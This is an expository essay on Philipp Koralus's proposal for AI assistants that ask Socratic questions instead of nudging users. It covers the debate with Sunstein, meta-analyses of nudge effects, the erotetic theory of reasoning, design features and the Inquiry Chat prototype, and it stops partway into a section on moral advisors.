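# Philipp Koralus's "philosophic turn": AI agents that support people's own inquiry

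## The case against AI systems that nudge

In *The philosophic turn for AI agents* (2025), published in *Mind & Society*, the philosopher Philipp Koralus proposes that AI assistants should help people reach their own judgments by raising well-chosen questions. He contrasts these with assistants that steer users toward outcomes someone else has picked. His model is the Socratic dialogue, in which one person questions another until that person's view holds up or changes.

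Koralus founded the Human-Centered AI Lab (HAI Lab) at the University of Oxford in 2024 and directs it. According to HAI Lab, he also became the university's first McCord Professor of Philosophy and AI. The Cosmos Institute gave the lab its founding support and endowed the chair, according to the University of Oxford's *Launch of new Human-Centered AI Lab*. The AI entrepreneur Brendan McCord founded and chairs the institute, which is a non-profit. In the Cosmos Institute's *A Letter, Year End 2025*, McCord gives the institute's aims as autonomy, truth-seeking and decentralization, and lists Koralus's paper among the research it supported. In 2024 the institute's mission page, which Daily Nous quoted in *New "Human-Centered AI Lab" at Oxford*, listed "reason" instead of truth-seeking.

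### Losing agency or losing autonomy

The paper opens with a dilemma about whether to accept AI help with decisions, as modern life keeps adding choices and the stakes of many of them rise. Koralus defines agency as the ability to take effective means to one's ends, and a person who refuses AI help while competitors accept it may end up with very little agency. Autonomy is self-rule, which the April 2025 draft of the paper defines as ownership of one's judgments about what is so and what to do. A person who accepts AI help may lose autonomy, because the system that sorts and frames the options also introduces priorities, and over time those priorities determine where the person ends up.

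Koralus calls this second danger "autocomplete for life", a phrase he borrows from McCord. In a podcast interview, *From Philosophy to Code* (McCord and Green, 2025), McCord explained the phrase using the example of the "Claude boys", teenagers who let Anthropic's AI model Claude decide what they do all day. The Claude boys began as an internet joke, but McCord reports that some people then took up the habit in earnest.

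One tempting solution is to have AI systems improve people's lives while leaving everyone free to refuse. Koralus thinks governments tried this on a small scale before AI and called it nudging.

### Is nudging inevitable?

A nudge changes how options appear to people, and so what they choose, without removing any option. In the standard example, an employer that enrolls all its staff in a pension and lets them opt out will get more savers than one that offers the same plan but waits for staff to opt in. Choice architecture is the setting in which people choose, including defaults, order and wording. Defaults work partly because many people never read the form. Koralus points out that wording can matter even when everyone must fill in the form, since people asked which option they accept tend to choose differently from people asked which they reject.

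Cass Sunstein, the Harvard legal scholar who wrote *Nudge* (2008) with the economist Richard Thaler, holds that objecting to nudging in general is pointless because every choice has some architecture. "Nature itself nudges; so does the weather," he writes in an abstract that The Living Library reprinted in *Nudging and Choice Architecture*, and he adds customs, markets and governments to the list. In *Forcing People to Choose Is Paternalistic*, Sunstein (2017) argues that making people decide for themselves doesn't avoid the problem either. Many people do not wish to choose, so an employer who won't let staff proceed until they answer yes or no is also overriding their wishes.

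One of Koralus's answers is that framing effects are real but don't affect every choice. Psychologists have had to work hard to find reliable ones, and some, such as the endowment effect (valuing a thing more because one owns it), shrink as people gain trading experience. So many choices would turn out about the same under a wide range of equivalent presentations.

He also denies that an unplanned setting is a kind of design. Many old cities grew without a plan, and calling that growth "urban planning" would be like calling uncharted Amazon rainforest "garden architecture". Sunstein stretches the term "choice architecture" about that far in *The Ethics of Influence* (2016), where he counts a steep hill and a romantic moon as examples.

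Sunstein doubts that the distinction between acting and not acting is coherent. If it isn't, a government that leaves a default alone steers people just as much as one that designs a new default. Koralus's last answer is that a liberal state has to draw this distinction, whatever one thinks about individual morality, because there are many things it has no right to do anything about, and it must be able to leave them alone without this counting as an intervention.

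These answers defeat the broad claim but not the narrower one that some designed influence on people's choices is unavoidable. Someone has to choose a version of the pension form, knowing roughly what effect each will have. Koralus more or less concedes this when he grants that turning every default into a forced choice would overtax people's attention. Sunstein's examples of hills and moons do not justify designed nudges in general, though he does not quite claim that they do. He rules out nudges with illicit ends, such as entrenching a government, and he holds that officials owe citizens transparency and should avoid manipulation. Koralus accepts those conditions and concludes that each nudge needs its own political justification, like any other policy.

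### How much nudges do

Koralus supports his point that framing effects are patchy by citing *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022), one side of a dispute from that year. A team led by Stephanie Mertens had pooled 447 effect sizes from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which researchers count as small to medium. But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. When Maier and colleagues corrected for this bias by averaging over several statistical models, most of the effect disappeared.

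| Type of nudge | Before correction | After correction | After correction, most precise estimates only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information (what people are told) | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure (how the options are arranged) | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance (help with following through) | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The corrected average effect of nudges is 0.04, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.14, and the data support neither an effect nor its absence. The evidence points against an average effect for nudges that provide information or assistance, and is inconclusive for nudges that change how choices are structured. A second team, led by Barnabás Szászi, estimated the corrected overall average at −0.01.

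An average effect near zero can hide large differences between nudges. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91% of the observed effects are positive, which the correction models explain by assuming many unpublished negative results. The same data would appear if most nudges did almost nothing and a few did a lot. Replication Index's own corrected mean for the positive results is 0.37, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60, but this leaves out every nudge that backfired, so it does not predict what an untried nudge will do. Maier and colleagues also found that effects varied in every category of nudge and in every domain except finance, and they allow that some nudges may work. Doubts about the average remain, however. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reaches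 a similar conclusion about climate measures that offer people no incentives, after correcting for publication bias.

The dispute over how well nudges work is more awkward for Koralus than he acknowledges. If nudges barely change anyone's behavior, they are a poor tool of government but also little threat to autonomy. The worry remains because their effects vary, and a system that could learn which frame influences which person would not be limited to the average effect. This is an inference from the figures, and the meta-analyses did not test it.

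### The pension default over time

Koralus objects even to a default that works and is the right one, and he traces this objection to the economist Friedrich Hayek and the philosopher Karl Popper. He wants to protect what he calls decentralized adaptive learning, in which many independent people or groups correct errors and adjust to change without a central planner. Prices form this way as buyers and sellers respond to their own circumstances. Scientific knowledge also develops this way, since researchers with overlapping expertise check one another and no agency decides what "the science" is. Koralus argues that the ability to adapt is worth more in the long run than any particular result it has produced, because the world keeps changing.

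Koralus then returns to the pension example. For much of the twentieth century, employees in Europe and the United States could commonly expect a pension that their employer defined, often as a share of final salary. Accepting what they were given without much thought was a sensible habit, but it became a bad one when the financial environment changed and governments reformed pensions. The old arrangement had probably left people worse at financial planning by doing it for them. Default enrollment may do this again, even though it seems a fair remedy, much like a diversion sign after a planned road closure.

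A default may also help change the conditions that made it a good choice. Default plans favor index funds, which hold a whole market at low fees. If enough money flows into them, financial stability could suffer, as some economists fear, and the economy could become less innovative. Or privately owned AI companies could take most of the economy's gains, which funds of publicly listed shares would miss. Koralus does not predict any of this. He wants to show that a default can suit present conditions and still leave people badly prepared if those conditions change.

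The argument's weak point is its evidence. Koralus offers no measurement showing that default enrollment makes people worse planners, only a judgment about the older system's effect, which he qualifies with "likely". A default could also have the opposite effect by freeing attention that people can use to learn about something else, a possibility he does not weigh in the pension case. Standard contracts in markets and standard methods in science are common examples of such defaults. He also admits in a footnote that decentralization guarantees neither openness to new ideas nor incentives that favor truth. The argument gives a reason to ask how a default affects people's ability to adapt, and the answer could differ between defaults.

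### Sunstein's choice engines

Sunstein starts from a different weakness of nudges, which is that they treat everyone alike. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks have less effect on people with self-control problems than on others, and the average person in one large sample would have paid about a dollar not to see the warnings. In *Brave New World?* (2024), Sunstein concludes that an intervention can improve average behavior and still make people worse off on the whole. His remedy is the "choice engine", a tool that uses facts about a person's situation and preferences to recommend one option or a short list. With AI, it could place each employee in the pension plan that best fits their age, income and family.

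The case for AI nudges is serious. People often give too little weight to their future interests. In one study that Sunstein cites, car buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs as worth only 16 to 39 cents of purchase price. A label on the windshield may not correct this, and a ban on cars that use a lot of fuel would hurt drivers who have good reasons to want them. An AI "choice engine" could rank cars as good, better and best for a particular buyer and leave every car on sale.

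Sunstein also acknowledges that an engine might have biases of its own, or serve the pension provider instead of the worker. He distinguishes "light patterns", design tricks that help consumers, from "dark patterns" that harm them, and calls for legal safeguards against deception and manipulation. Engines could show their rankings with and without the costs a purchase imposes on other people, and users might choose which kind of engine they want. In *Liberal AI* (2026), he says that illiberal AI already exists but still holds that AI that respects freedom of choice is possible. The Institute for Ethics in AI, which houses Koralus's lab, scheduled a lecture by Sunstein with the same title for May 2026.

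### What changes when AI does the nudging

Koralus argues that the AI versions of many existing nudges make sense only if someone other than the user largely controls the system. A health agency may put a gruesome warning on a soda can, but hardly anyone would buy a personal assistant that shows them gruesome warnings they dislike.

Koralus argues too hastily here, since some people evidently do want to be nudged. Sunstein reports that people are willing, on average, to pay for reports on their home energy use, a well-known nudge, though some would pay not to get them. Still, Sunstein describes his engines as "authorized or required by law", and Koralus has in mind engines that the law requires.

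Central control combined with personalization makes nudges hard to inspect. People can argue in public about a warning label that everyone sees, but if only some shoppers see it, they have no common experience to argue from. Koralus recalls the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which centered on political messages tailored to models of individual people. In the extreme case, he suggests, the only thing everyone would share is a notice that their AI "may contain nudges in the public interest", which would be about as useful as a cookie banner. Personalized nudges would then fail Sunstein's own test of transparency.

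Sunstein could answer that an auditor can examine an engine's rules even when no two users see the same screen. Neither author develops this reply. Audits might expose some hidden abuses, but specialists would do the checking, and Koralus wants the whole community to be able to notice a nudge and object to it.

AI nudges could also have a wider scope than older ones, which touched a few decisions, such as pensions and organ donation. An assistant that people consult about everything could frame every decision they make. Any nudge depends on a model of how the world works, and people would seldom get to consider or try the options that the model ranks low. People also find out what they value partly by making decisions, so a system involved in most of their decisions could shape the standards by which they later judge it. Letting the system revise its own model and values would keep it up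 to date but give it still more control.

Shared criteria also attract manipulation. Firms already sell services that help businesses show up in ChatGPT's answers, as they long have for search engines. The more decisions depend on one set of criteria, the more there is to gain from gaming them. Koralus notes that criteria can become shared without any central authority, when many models learn from the same data and so behave alike. Question-asking assistants are therefore open to the same manipulation if they all run on a few similar models.

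### How far the argument reaches

Koralus writes that defaults and framing can be legitimate, and that having too many choices is itself a threat to agency. The objection about inspection applies to nudges that are both personalized and centrally controlled. It doesn't apply to a single pension default printed in the staff handbook, and it largely doesn't apply to a choice engine that a person picks freely and whose criteria they can read and change. The ownership and privacy features Koralus wants for his own assistant would bring a choice engine closer to that kind.

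The argument from learning also applies to engines that people own and understand, because they could stop practicing judgment with those too. McCord makes this point in the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a reply to *Liberal AI*, where he objects even to well-meant engines that are easy to opt out of. Following John Stuart Mill, he argues that judgment grows with use, and that someone who lets an engine weigh every important choice for ten years keeps the right to refuse its advice but loses the skill that made the right worth having. His evidence includes a study by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice work and 17% lower on exams taken without it. The study covered only schoolwork, so it is weak evidence about decisions like choosing a car or a pension. If McCord is right, though, giving users control of their choice engines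 is not enough to protect their judgment.

Koralus holds that any nudge, whoever controls it, risks leaving people with a judgment that would not survive the further questions they themselves think they should face. He describes a judgment that would survive them as being in erotetic equilibrium. A pension default avoids this problem if employees would still endorse it after such questioning, even if they never read the form.

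## How questions change judgments in the erotetic theory

Koralus's idea of erotetic equilibrium comes from a theory of human reasoning that he had been developing for more than a decade before his paper on AI agents. In *The Erotetic Theory of Reasoning*, Koralus and Mascarenhas (2013) wanted to explain why people keep making the same logical mistakes yet can learn to reason correctly. They concluded that people go wrong because they hurry to settle a question, and that they can correct themselves by asking more questions. Koralus extended the theory to probability and decisions in his book *Reason and Inquiry* (2023), whose later chapters he wrote with the computer scientist Sean Moss.

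### A fallacy, and the question that removes it

In the theory, a question is a set of alternative states of affairs, and answering it means narrowing that set. A statement containing "or" raises a question in this sense. Suppose someone knows that a hand of cards contains an ace and a queen, or else a king and a jack. They also know that it contains an ace. What follows from these two facts?

Most people say that there is a queen. That doesn't follow, because a hand with an ace, a king and a jack but no queen fits both statements. When the psychologists Clare Walsh and Philip Johnson-Laird set problems of this form in 2004, only about 10% of participants answered correctly.

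Let P stand for the ace, Q for the queen, R for the king and S for the jack. The first premise gives the set {PQ, RS}. Each alternative lists only what the premise mentions, so RS doesn't rule out an ace. The second premise is P, and people treat it as the strongest possible answer to the question "PQ or RS?" Since P is part of PQ and not of RS, they drop RS. They are left with {PQ} and conclude Q.

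The mistake was dropping RS, since P is compatible with it. Koralus and Mascarenhas suggest that people rush to an answer because it is uncomfortable to leave a question open, which means keeping several possibilities in mind while others expect an answer.

The person can avoid the mistake by first asking whether P is true in the second case too. This splits RS into a case with an ace (RSP) and a case without one (RS-not-P). PQ stays as it is because it already includes P.

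| Stage | No further question | After asking about P |
|---|---|---|
| First premise | {PQ, RS} | {PQ, RSP, RS-not-P} |
| Second premise, P | {PQ} | {PQ, RSP} |
| Does Q seem to follow? | Yes | No |

Valid conclusions survive further questions. From "if there is an ace, there is a king" and "there is an ace", nearly everyone infers a king. *Humans in Humans Out* (Koralus and Wang-Maścianica, 2023) explains this inference in the same way as the fallacy. The first premise gives the alternatives "ace and king" and "no ace", and the second premise selects "ace and king". Asking whether the no-ace case might also contain a king only produces more cases without an ace, and the second premise rules them all out.

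Koralus and Mascarenhas prove that, in their model, people who ask about every basic statement in a premise before accepting the premise will draw only valid conclusions. The result covers reasoning with "and", "or", "not" and some uses of "if". The philosopher Daniel Hoek (2023), in *Review of Philipp Koralus' Reason and Inquiry*, found that the book's first version of this theorem is not quite true as stated, though an extra condition repairs it.

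The book applies the same pattern to shopping. A magazine offers an online subscription for $59, a print subscription for $125, and both together for $125. Hardly anyone wants print alone, but listing it makes more people choose the combination. Koralus and Moss treat the choice as a question with three answers: online is the best deal, print is, or the combination is. Shoppers notice at once that the combination beats print at the same price. Only the third answer includes that fact, so they drop the other two, although they have not compared the combination with the cheap online subscription.

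### Reversing the premises

If people treat "there is an ace" as an answer, it should matter whether they have a question in mind when they hear it. The theory therefore predicts fewer mistakes when the simple premise comes before the "or" premise. Mascarenhas and Koralus tested this in *Illusory inferences* (2015) on two groups of about 120 online workers. Each person wrote down what, if anything, followed in four card problems like the one above and four control problems. One group saw the "or" premise first and the other saw it second.

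When the "or" premise came first, 90% to 94% of people committed the fallacy, depending on the problem, compared with 81% to 84% when the order was reversed. The average fell from about 92% to 82%, which is statistically significant but not by a wide margin (p just under 0.04). Order made no significant difference to the control problems, on which only 13% or 14% of the first group made a mistake.

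The two groups also differed in average age (35 and 30) and in their proportion of women, which weakens the comparison. Another experiment in the same paper avoids this problem because all 977 participants saw problems in both orders. It replaced "or" with "some", which the theory treats as a long series of "or"s (this one, or that one, and so on). From "some firmicute produces endospores" and "Clostridium is a firmicute", about 40% wrongly concluded that Clostridium produces endospores. Participants made significantly fewer such mistakes when the order was reversed.

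Still, four in five people committed the card fallacy with the premises in the less tempting order. Mascarenhas and Koralus tentatively suggest that these people saw that nothing new followed, then went back and considered the premises in the other order. That may be right, but it has to explain most of the answers in the reversed group, and the experiment did not check whether anyone reread the premises.

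### Mental models and other criticisms

The main rival is Johnson-Laird's mental-model theory, on which people reason by building models of the possibilities in which the premises hold. In Walsh and Johnson-Laird's own problem, either Jane is kneeling by the fire and looking at the TV, or else Mark is standing at the window and peering into the garden. On their account, people who then learn that Jane is kneeling match this to the possibilities that involve her, and in all of these she is also looking at the TV.

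Mascarenhas and Koralus object that matching should work equally well in either order. They add that it shouldn't need two premises about the same individual. The card problems show this, since "a king" in one premise need not be the same king as in the other. They allow that mental-model theorists could revise their account to fit the order effect. The two theories are closely related, as the 2013 paper names mental-model theory as a key inspiration and uses mental models to represent premises.

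Later work challenges both accounts. Under the erotetic theory's formal rule, an answer favors an alternative when the two share a basic statement. In *Indirect illusory inferences from disjunction*, Sablé-Meyer and Mascarenhas (2022) asked one group of people how strongly pairs of statements depend on each other causally. These ratings predicted almost perfectly how often a second group fell for the fallacy, while exact overlap in content did not explain it. People may well be jumping to the answer that the new information best supports, as the theory holds, but the rule for what counts as support needs to change. They are also probably not just misreading the word "or", because Mascarenhas and colleagues still found a weaker form of the fallacy when they presented the problem in pictures alone.

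Hoek accepts that mistakes in logic, probability and choice share a pattern, but he doubts that Koralus has found a single theory of all reasoning. Koralus revises the model for each new domain, and by the middle chapters some definitions fill half a page. To fit the model to a particular mistake, he also has to assume how people interpret that problem, and he uses more than one rule for reading "if". This flexibility makes it easier to accommodate mistakes that psychologists already know about. The order effect and the fallacies with "some" are stronger evidence for the theory because it predicted them.

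Koralus's proposal for AI relies on only a small part of the theory. It assumes that people choose among a limited set of alternatives, under some pressure to settle on one, and Hoek thinks the shared pattern supports this whether or not one adopts the full model. It also assumes that a well-chosen question corrects people's mistakes, but there is less evidence for this. The proof shows that questions do so in the model, but the card experiments varied the order of the premises and did not give anyone the extra question about the ace. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica tested question-based instructions on language models rather than people.

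### Erotetic equilibrium

A judgment is in erotetic equilibrium when a person could still reach it whatever further questions they considered. "There is a queen" fails this test as soon as someone asks about the ace. In *Reason and Inquiry*, Koralus argues that conclusions in equilibrium meet the usual standards of logic, probability and rational choice. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) describe this as convergence, in which people's conclusions approach those standards as they raise more alternatives.

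Nobody can raise every question. In the card problem, asking about all four cards turns two alternatives into seven, and Koralus and Mascarenhas accept an estimate that people can hold at most five to seven in mind. Most real decisions involve far more than four unknowns. In his paper on AI agents, Koralus therefore requires a judgment to survive only "an appropriate range" of questions, and he says people seek equilibrium "weakly". They respond when a question that would change their view comes up, but they don't look for every question they could ask. Someone who did would end up paralyzed or a skeptic. A judgment can be in equilibrium even if the person who holds it has never questioned it, because the test is what would happen if they did.

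People make this easier by arranging their surroundings. Koralus calls a place where quick answers tend to be good an "erotetic home", and his example is a refrigerator. If I have stocked mine with care, I can decide what to eat by looking inside, and I would probably make the same choice after considering questions about health or about going out to shop. If it holds mostly cake and champagne, I probably wouldn't stand by the easiest choice on reflection.

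A person may ignore some questions. Scientists can analyze an experiment without first ruling out that an evil demon is faking their observations. They have no answer to the skeptic and treat the question as irrelevant to their work. Likewise, a guest at a lovely dinner doesn't have to ask whether there is another table somewhere with even lovelier friends. Koralus adds that this holds even if the guest would recognize the other table as better if they considered it. The guest would be irrational only if they denied that the other table was better when directly faced with the choice.

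The guest was doing nothing wrong until somebody mentioned the other table, so an assistant that raises the matter can spoil the guest's evening, even with a relevant and honest question. Koralus does not discuss this case, though he wants an assistant to keep the mental burden on its user low. He also admits that nobody can fully settle which questions are appropriate, because an inquiry into that would have to settle its own limits too. In practice he relies on communities of truth-seekers, who have a shared sense of what one ought to ask, which he calls an inquiry complex.

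### Why a changed view can still be one's own

Koralus uses equilibrium to explain how an outsider can change a person's judgment while the judgment remains the person's own. Ordinary perception routinely changes judgments in this way. For example, someone who wonders whether it is raining and then sees the rain forms a new view that is plainly their own.

His main example is familiar in philosophy. Suppose a person holds that knowledge is justified true belief, and that looking at a watch is a good way to justify a belief about the time. At noon their watch shows twelve, so they believe it is noon, but the watch has stopped. The belief is true and, by their own standard, justified. When asked whether this person knew what time it was, most people say no, and are then likely to change their view of what knowledge is.

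Koralus argues that a person's new view is their own whether the question that prompted it occurred to them or came from Socrates. The question makes them consider a kind of case they had overlooked, much as the question about the ace does, and they judge that case for themselves. If human reason has a built-in aim of weakly seeking equilibrium, as Koralus claims, then a question that helps a person toward equilibrium serves an aim they already have, so they own the result even if the question came from an AI system.

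The claim about reason's aim is the step most open to doubt. In 2013 Koralus and Mascarenhas wrote that untrained reasoning aims to answer questions as quickly as possible. The experiments on fallacies fit that description well, but they are weaker evidence that people also want answers that would survive more questions. Koralus can reply that weak seeking requires only that people give up a conclusion when a question shows them what is wrong with it. That is plausible for card problems but less obvious for politics or religion, where people often have a stake in the answer.

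A question can also be harmful. Koralus imagines ordering dinner in a hurry from a delivery service with a practically endless menu. He usually orders fish and vegetables from the nearest good restaurant, and he would probably choose the same after careful thought. Then the app shows a large banner that reads "Have you seen what's most popular today in your area?" He worries about missing out and orders the popular dish. The banner has led him to choose on grounds he would reject on reflection, even though it removed no options and contained nothing false. On his account, a nudge can threaten autonomy by disrupting the shortcuts that usually lead a busy person to judgments they would stand by.

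The same banner could help someone else. A visitor who doesn't know the city might, on reflection, treat popularity as a sensible guide to restaurants, and the platform's designer could fairly say that the banner draws on many customers' experience. Whether a prompt upsets equilibrium depends on what the person who sees it would endorse.

Some frames bring people closer to it. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica discuss research in which people were less likely to buy an entertaining video when the alternative was described as saving the money for other purchases than when it was described only as not buying the video. Mentioning other purchases reminds people what else they could do with the money, and so raises a question they would want to have considered. This wording is also a nudge, so Koralus's theory gives no reason to reject all nudges.

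### Stable judgments and lost skills

A judgment can survive every question its owner thinks appropriate and still be false. The formal guarantee concerns what follows from the premises and does not correct false ones. If the person who described the hand of cards was lying, flawless reasoning will lead to a false conclusion. Wider questioning may expose the lie, but only if the reasoner thinks to ask about the source and can find out more. An assistant could therefore preserve a person's autonomy in Koralus's sense without bringing them nearer to the truth. This does not refute the claim about autonomy, since a mistaken judgment can still be a person's own.

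The phrase "by our own lights" raises a further difficulty. If years of flattery or propaganda have shaped what someone values, their judgments may survive questioning because their answers come from the same influence. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) defines autonomy within a domain, such as medicine or finance, as having both the skill to make informed judgments there and values that are authentically one's own. The second condition addresses such cases. Koralus could say that an appropriate range of questions includes some about where one's values came from, but he has not made this a requirement, and a person under such an influence may not think those questions appropriate.

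The skill condition raises a more practical problem. A person's competence can fade even as the judgments they reach with help get better, and equilibrium is a property of the judgments rather than the person. Buijsman and colleagues cite finance professionals who reported knowing less about their customers and being less able to do tasks without AI as they relied on it more. They also cite evidence that auditors who had worked mainly with support software did worse at audit tasks than others with similar experience.

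Most of Buijsman and colleagues' examples involve systems that recommend an answer or do part of the work, so a defender of Koralus could say that questions are different because the user still has to think. One example is closer to his assistant. Students reviewing one another's work gave more specific and relevant feedback when an AI tool prompted them, but their comments became shorter and more generic after the researchers took the tool away. This suggests that good prompts can improve people's work without teaching them to prompt themselves. Buijsman and colleagues note that the study did not cover long-term effects, so it does not show that the students lost a skill they once had.

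Buijsman and colleagues also point out that AI systems seldom show signs of failing. A radiologist can see that a patient moved during a scan, but a user often cannot tell a reliable output from an unreliable one. A user might therefore answer every question the assistant asks and feel sure that their view holds up, although the assistant never asked the one question that would have changed their mind. Someone who is out of practice at raising their own questions would be less likely to notice the gap.

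Buijsman and colleagues are not very worried about programmers losing the ability to write code unaided, provided that they do better work with AI than they did before. They worry much more about people losing the ability to make decisions and control their own values. Koralus has reason to share that worry, because he objected that pension defaults may leave people less able to adapt when circumstances change. By the same reasoning, he would need to show that people who use a questioning assistant for years can still question their own judgments without it.

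## How the proposed AI assistant would work

Koralus models his assistant on a good philosophy tutor. The tutor makes sure the student knows the main views and questions on a subject, then helps the student work through them to reach a considered view, rather than repeat someone else's opinion or hold on to a naive one.

Tutors have opinions too, and these affect which questions they raise. A tutor who thinks the stopped watch refutes the definition of knowledge as justified true belief will make sure that students who hold that definition consider the case. But a student can consider it and still say that the person looking at the watch knew the time. Koralus counts this as success if the student's view survives the question in the student's own judgment. Some answers rest on intuitions that nobody can break down further, so tutor and student can both reach equilibrium and still disagree.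 A beginner may not be able to tell what the tutor thinks.

Koralus contrasts philosophy with rhetoric, which changes people's views for some practical purpose, whether or not that brings them closer to the truth. He argues that the recommender systems behind social media and shopping sites have already automated much of rhetoric, and that developers should now try to automate philosophy. Since a question can also be a sales pitch, as in a delivery app's banner, he requires the assistant itself to seek the truth.

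### What an inquiry complex contains

A human tutor knows from experience which questions matter, whereas the assistant would take them from inquiry complexes. HAI Lab's *The Inquiry Complex* defines one as a structured set of questions around a central question. The relevant community tends to agree that anyone with a serious view must address these questions. The stopped watch and the skeptic's evil demon would both belong in the inquiry complex for "What is knowledge?", though laboratory scientists could leave the demon out of theirs.

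An inquiry complex doesn't need a settled answer to its central question. Koralus points out that philosophers with opposed views often agree on whether a piece of work is good, because they judge it mainly by whether it deals with the central issues. Both sides have reason to count a strong objection to a view among those issues, since the view's critics want to raise it and its supporters need to answer it.

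Communities of truth-seekers would maintain these lists and revise them as they learn, without a central editor. Koralus does not say who may add or remove a question, or what happens when members disagree. Academic philosophers share training and journals, which makes agreement easier, but political opponents often disagree about which question is central. In the abortion debate, one side may start by asking what moral status the fetus has, and the other by asking who has the right to decide what happens to a woman's body. Each might accept the other's question on the list, but they would still argue about which comes first.

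### Eight design features

Koralus lists eight features the assistant needs and calls the first two the most central. The next three protect users from indirect threats to their autonomy, because a system that people consult on every subject can affect the choices that define who they are. The last three keep the system adaptable.

| Feature | What it requires | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
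| Seeking equilibrium | The assistant helps the user reach a stable judgment efficiently | Too much mental effort |
| Individual inquiry complexes | The assistant works from the user's own sets of questions, including those of communities the user wants to join | Questions that reflect someone else's standards |
| Privacy | Protection fit for freedom of thought, a higher standard than for freedom of expression | Users censoring themselves while they think |
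| Security | Resistance to injected instructions and impersonation | Outsiders tampering with the assistant |
| Control and ownership | Users control the assistant's setup and its inquiry complexes | Unauthorized changes, loss of service, and pressure from companies or governments |
| Mutual learning | Assistants learn from users and from one another, with users' permission | Assistants that work in isolation |
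| Marketplace | Assistants and inquiry complexes compete for users | Lack of innovation |
| Modularity | Users can add new technology around a core they own | Having to give up control to stay up to date |

Some of these features conflict. A question that someone contributes to a shared pool can reveal what is troubling them. A person wondering whether to leave a religion might have an excellent question and good reason not to share it. Asking for permission protects that person, but the pool would then have the fewest questions on sensitive subjects, where others may need them most.

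Privacy also conflicts with using the best available models, which usually run on companies' computers. Koralus suggests storing inquiry complexes separately from the model that processes them, and sending requests to outside systems without having to trust a third party. He says this may require new concepts, which he leaves to others to work out.

The marketplace could undermine the search for equilibrium. Koralus wants assistants to compete on effectiveness, ease of use and fit with the user's personality. Users can judge ease of use within minutes, but they may never find out that an assistant failed to ask an important question. Competition could therefore reward assistants that are pleasant to talk to but require little thought from their users.

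Lara and del Valle (2026) face a similar problem in *Are You Sure This is What You Really Want?*, which proposes a recommender system that questions people about their preferences. They wonder whether anyone would put up with regular Socratic interrogation, and they are willing to let users switch it off. They hope people will value choices they have reasoned out for themselves, but admit that companies that profit from users' attention have little obvious reason to build such a system.

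Koralus wants the assistant to be secure enough that users do not have to second-guess what it tells them. This is reasonable if he means they should not have to worry about tampering. But users who never second-guessed its choice of questions would hand over part of the judgment the assistant is supposed to protect.

Koralus sees no reason in principle why designers can't solve these problems. The conflicts don't prove him wrong, but they will force designers to decide which features matter most. He calls the first two central but gives no other order of priority.

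### Inquiry Chat

HAI Lab has released a first proof of concept, Inquiry Chat, as open-source software. It works with an inquiry shard, a part of an inquiry complex stored as a graph of linked questions with background material for each. To make a shard, a user gives a source text to a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs software), which follows instructions supplied with the program. An AI system then takes the user through the questions in a Socratic style, by text or voice, and tracks their progress toward equilibrium.

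The release includes two shards from *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill's 1859 defense of individual freedom. It also has instructions for building an optional handheld voice device from standard parts.

In an invented example session, a user and the assistant discuss whether a government may ban an opinion because it is false. The user thinks it may, at least for false medical claims during an epidemic. The assistant asks who would decide which claims are false, and the user names the national health agency. The assistant then asks whether the agency has ever had to reverse its advice. The user admits that it has, but says it is right more often than the people it would silence. The assistant raises one of Mill's main points by asking how the agency would have discovered its mistakes if its critics had been unable to publish. The user had not considered this, and changes the proposed ban so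 that doctors and scientists may still criticize the agency.

Next the assistant brings up an example from the book. Mill thought that newspapers should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state may punish someone who says so to an angry mob outside a dealer's house. The assistant asks whether it also matters where people make medical claims. The user replies that a claim made online reaches the mob at once, so the distinction doesn't help much. Finally, the assistant asks whether people would still understand the case for vaccines if hardly anyone could dispute it. The user says they might understand it less well, but that this is acceptable while the epidemic lasts.

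Mill would have objected to this ban. The session may still have succeeded by Koralus's standard, because the user changed the part of the view that failed under questioning and can defend the rest.

Inquiry Chat implements only part of the design. It is meant to reach equilibrium, but HAI Lab tests for this with the further questions in the shard, which is much narrower than testing with an appropriate range of questions. A shard made from one book reflects one author's sense of what matters, and no community has had to agree on it. Users have some control because they can change the open-source software and build their own shards. HAI Lab doesn't describe any privacy protections, pooling of questions between users, or marketplace.

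HAI Lab also reports no tests with users. Such tests could show whether people's views hold up better when someone else questions them after a session, and whether the progress tracker distinguishes a considered answer from a merely fluent one. According to HAI Lab, Koralus is also working on a related project, an adaptive learning system to supplement the Oxford tutorial. His collaborators are Peter Danenberg, an engineer at Google DeepMind, and Edward Harcourt, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI.

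### Is choosing the questions a nudge?

In the session above, every question came from Mill. If the shard had come from a public-health handbook, the assistant might have asked how quickly a rumor can empty a vaccination clinic, and whether a correction has ever arrived in time. Those questions are as fair as Mill's, but they might have led the same user to settle on a wider ban. The main objection to the design is that an assistant that selects the questions also frames the choice, so it may be just another nudge. This objection extends Sunstein's claim that every choice has some architecture.

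Koralus's earlier research gives the objection some support. In his experiments with Mascarenhas, reversing the order of two premises changed how many people committed a fallacy. The order of an assistant's questions could also affect how users reason, even if they were all eventually asked the same ones.

Even a very open prompt can move people in a predictable direction. *Beyond argumentation*, a working paper from Stanford, describes two experiments with 5,000 participants on disputed issues in US politics. In one, an AI system prompted people to spell out arguments for their position. People with extreme views on gun regulation related to mental health became significantly more moderate than those who did other tasks, such as reflective writing. They may have noticed that their arguments were weak, so the result doesn't show that anyone manipulated them. But a designer could use such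 prompts to make citizens more moderate without recommending a position.

### The debate about moral advisors

Philosophers had already discussed these problems with AI systems that give moral advice. In some early proposals, users would choose or rank their values and the system would tell them what to do. Lara (2021) objects in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* that these users would not need to understand how the advice follows from their values, and that without the system they would reason no better than before.

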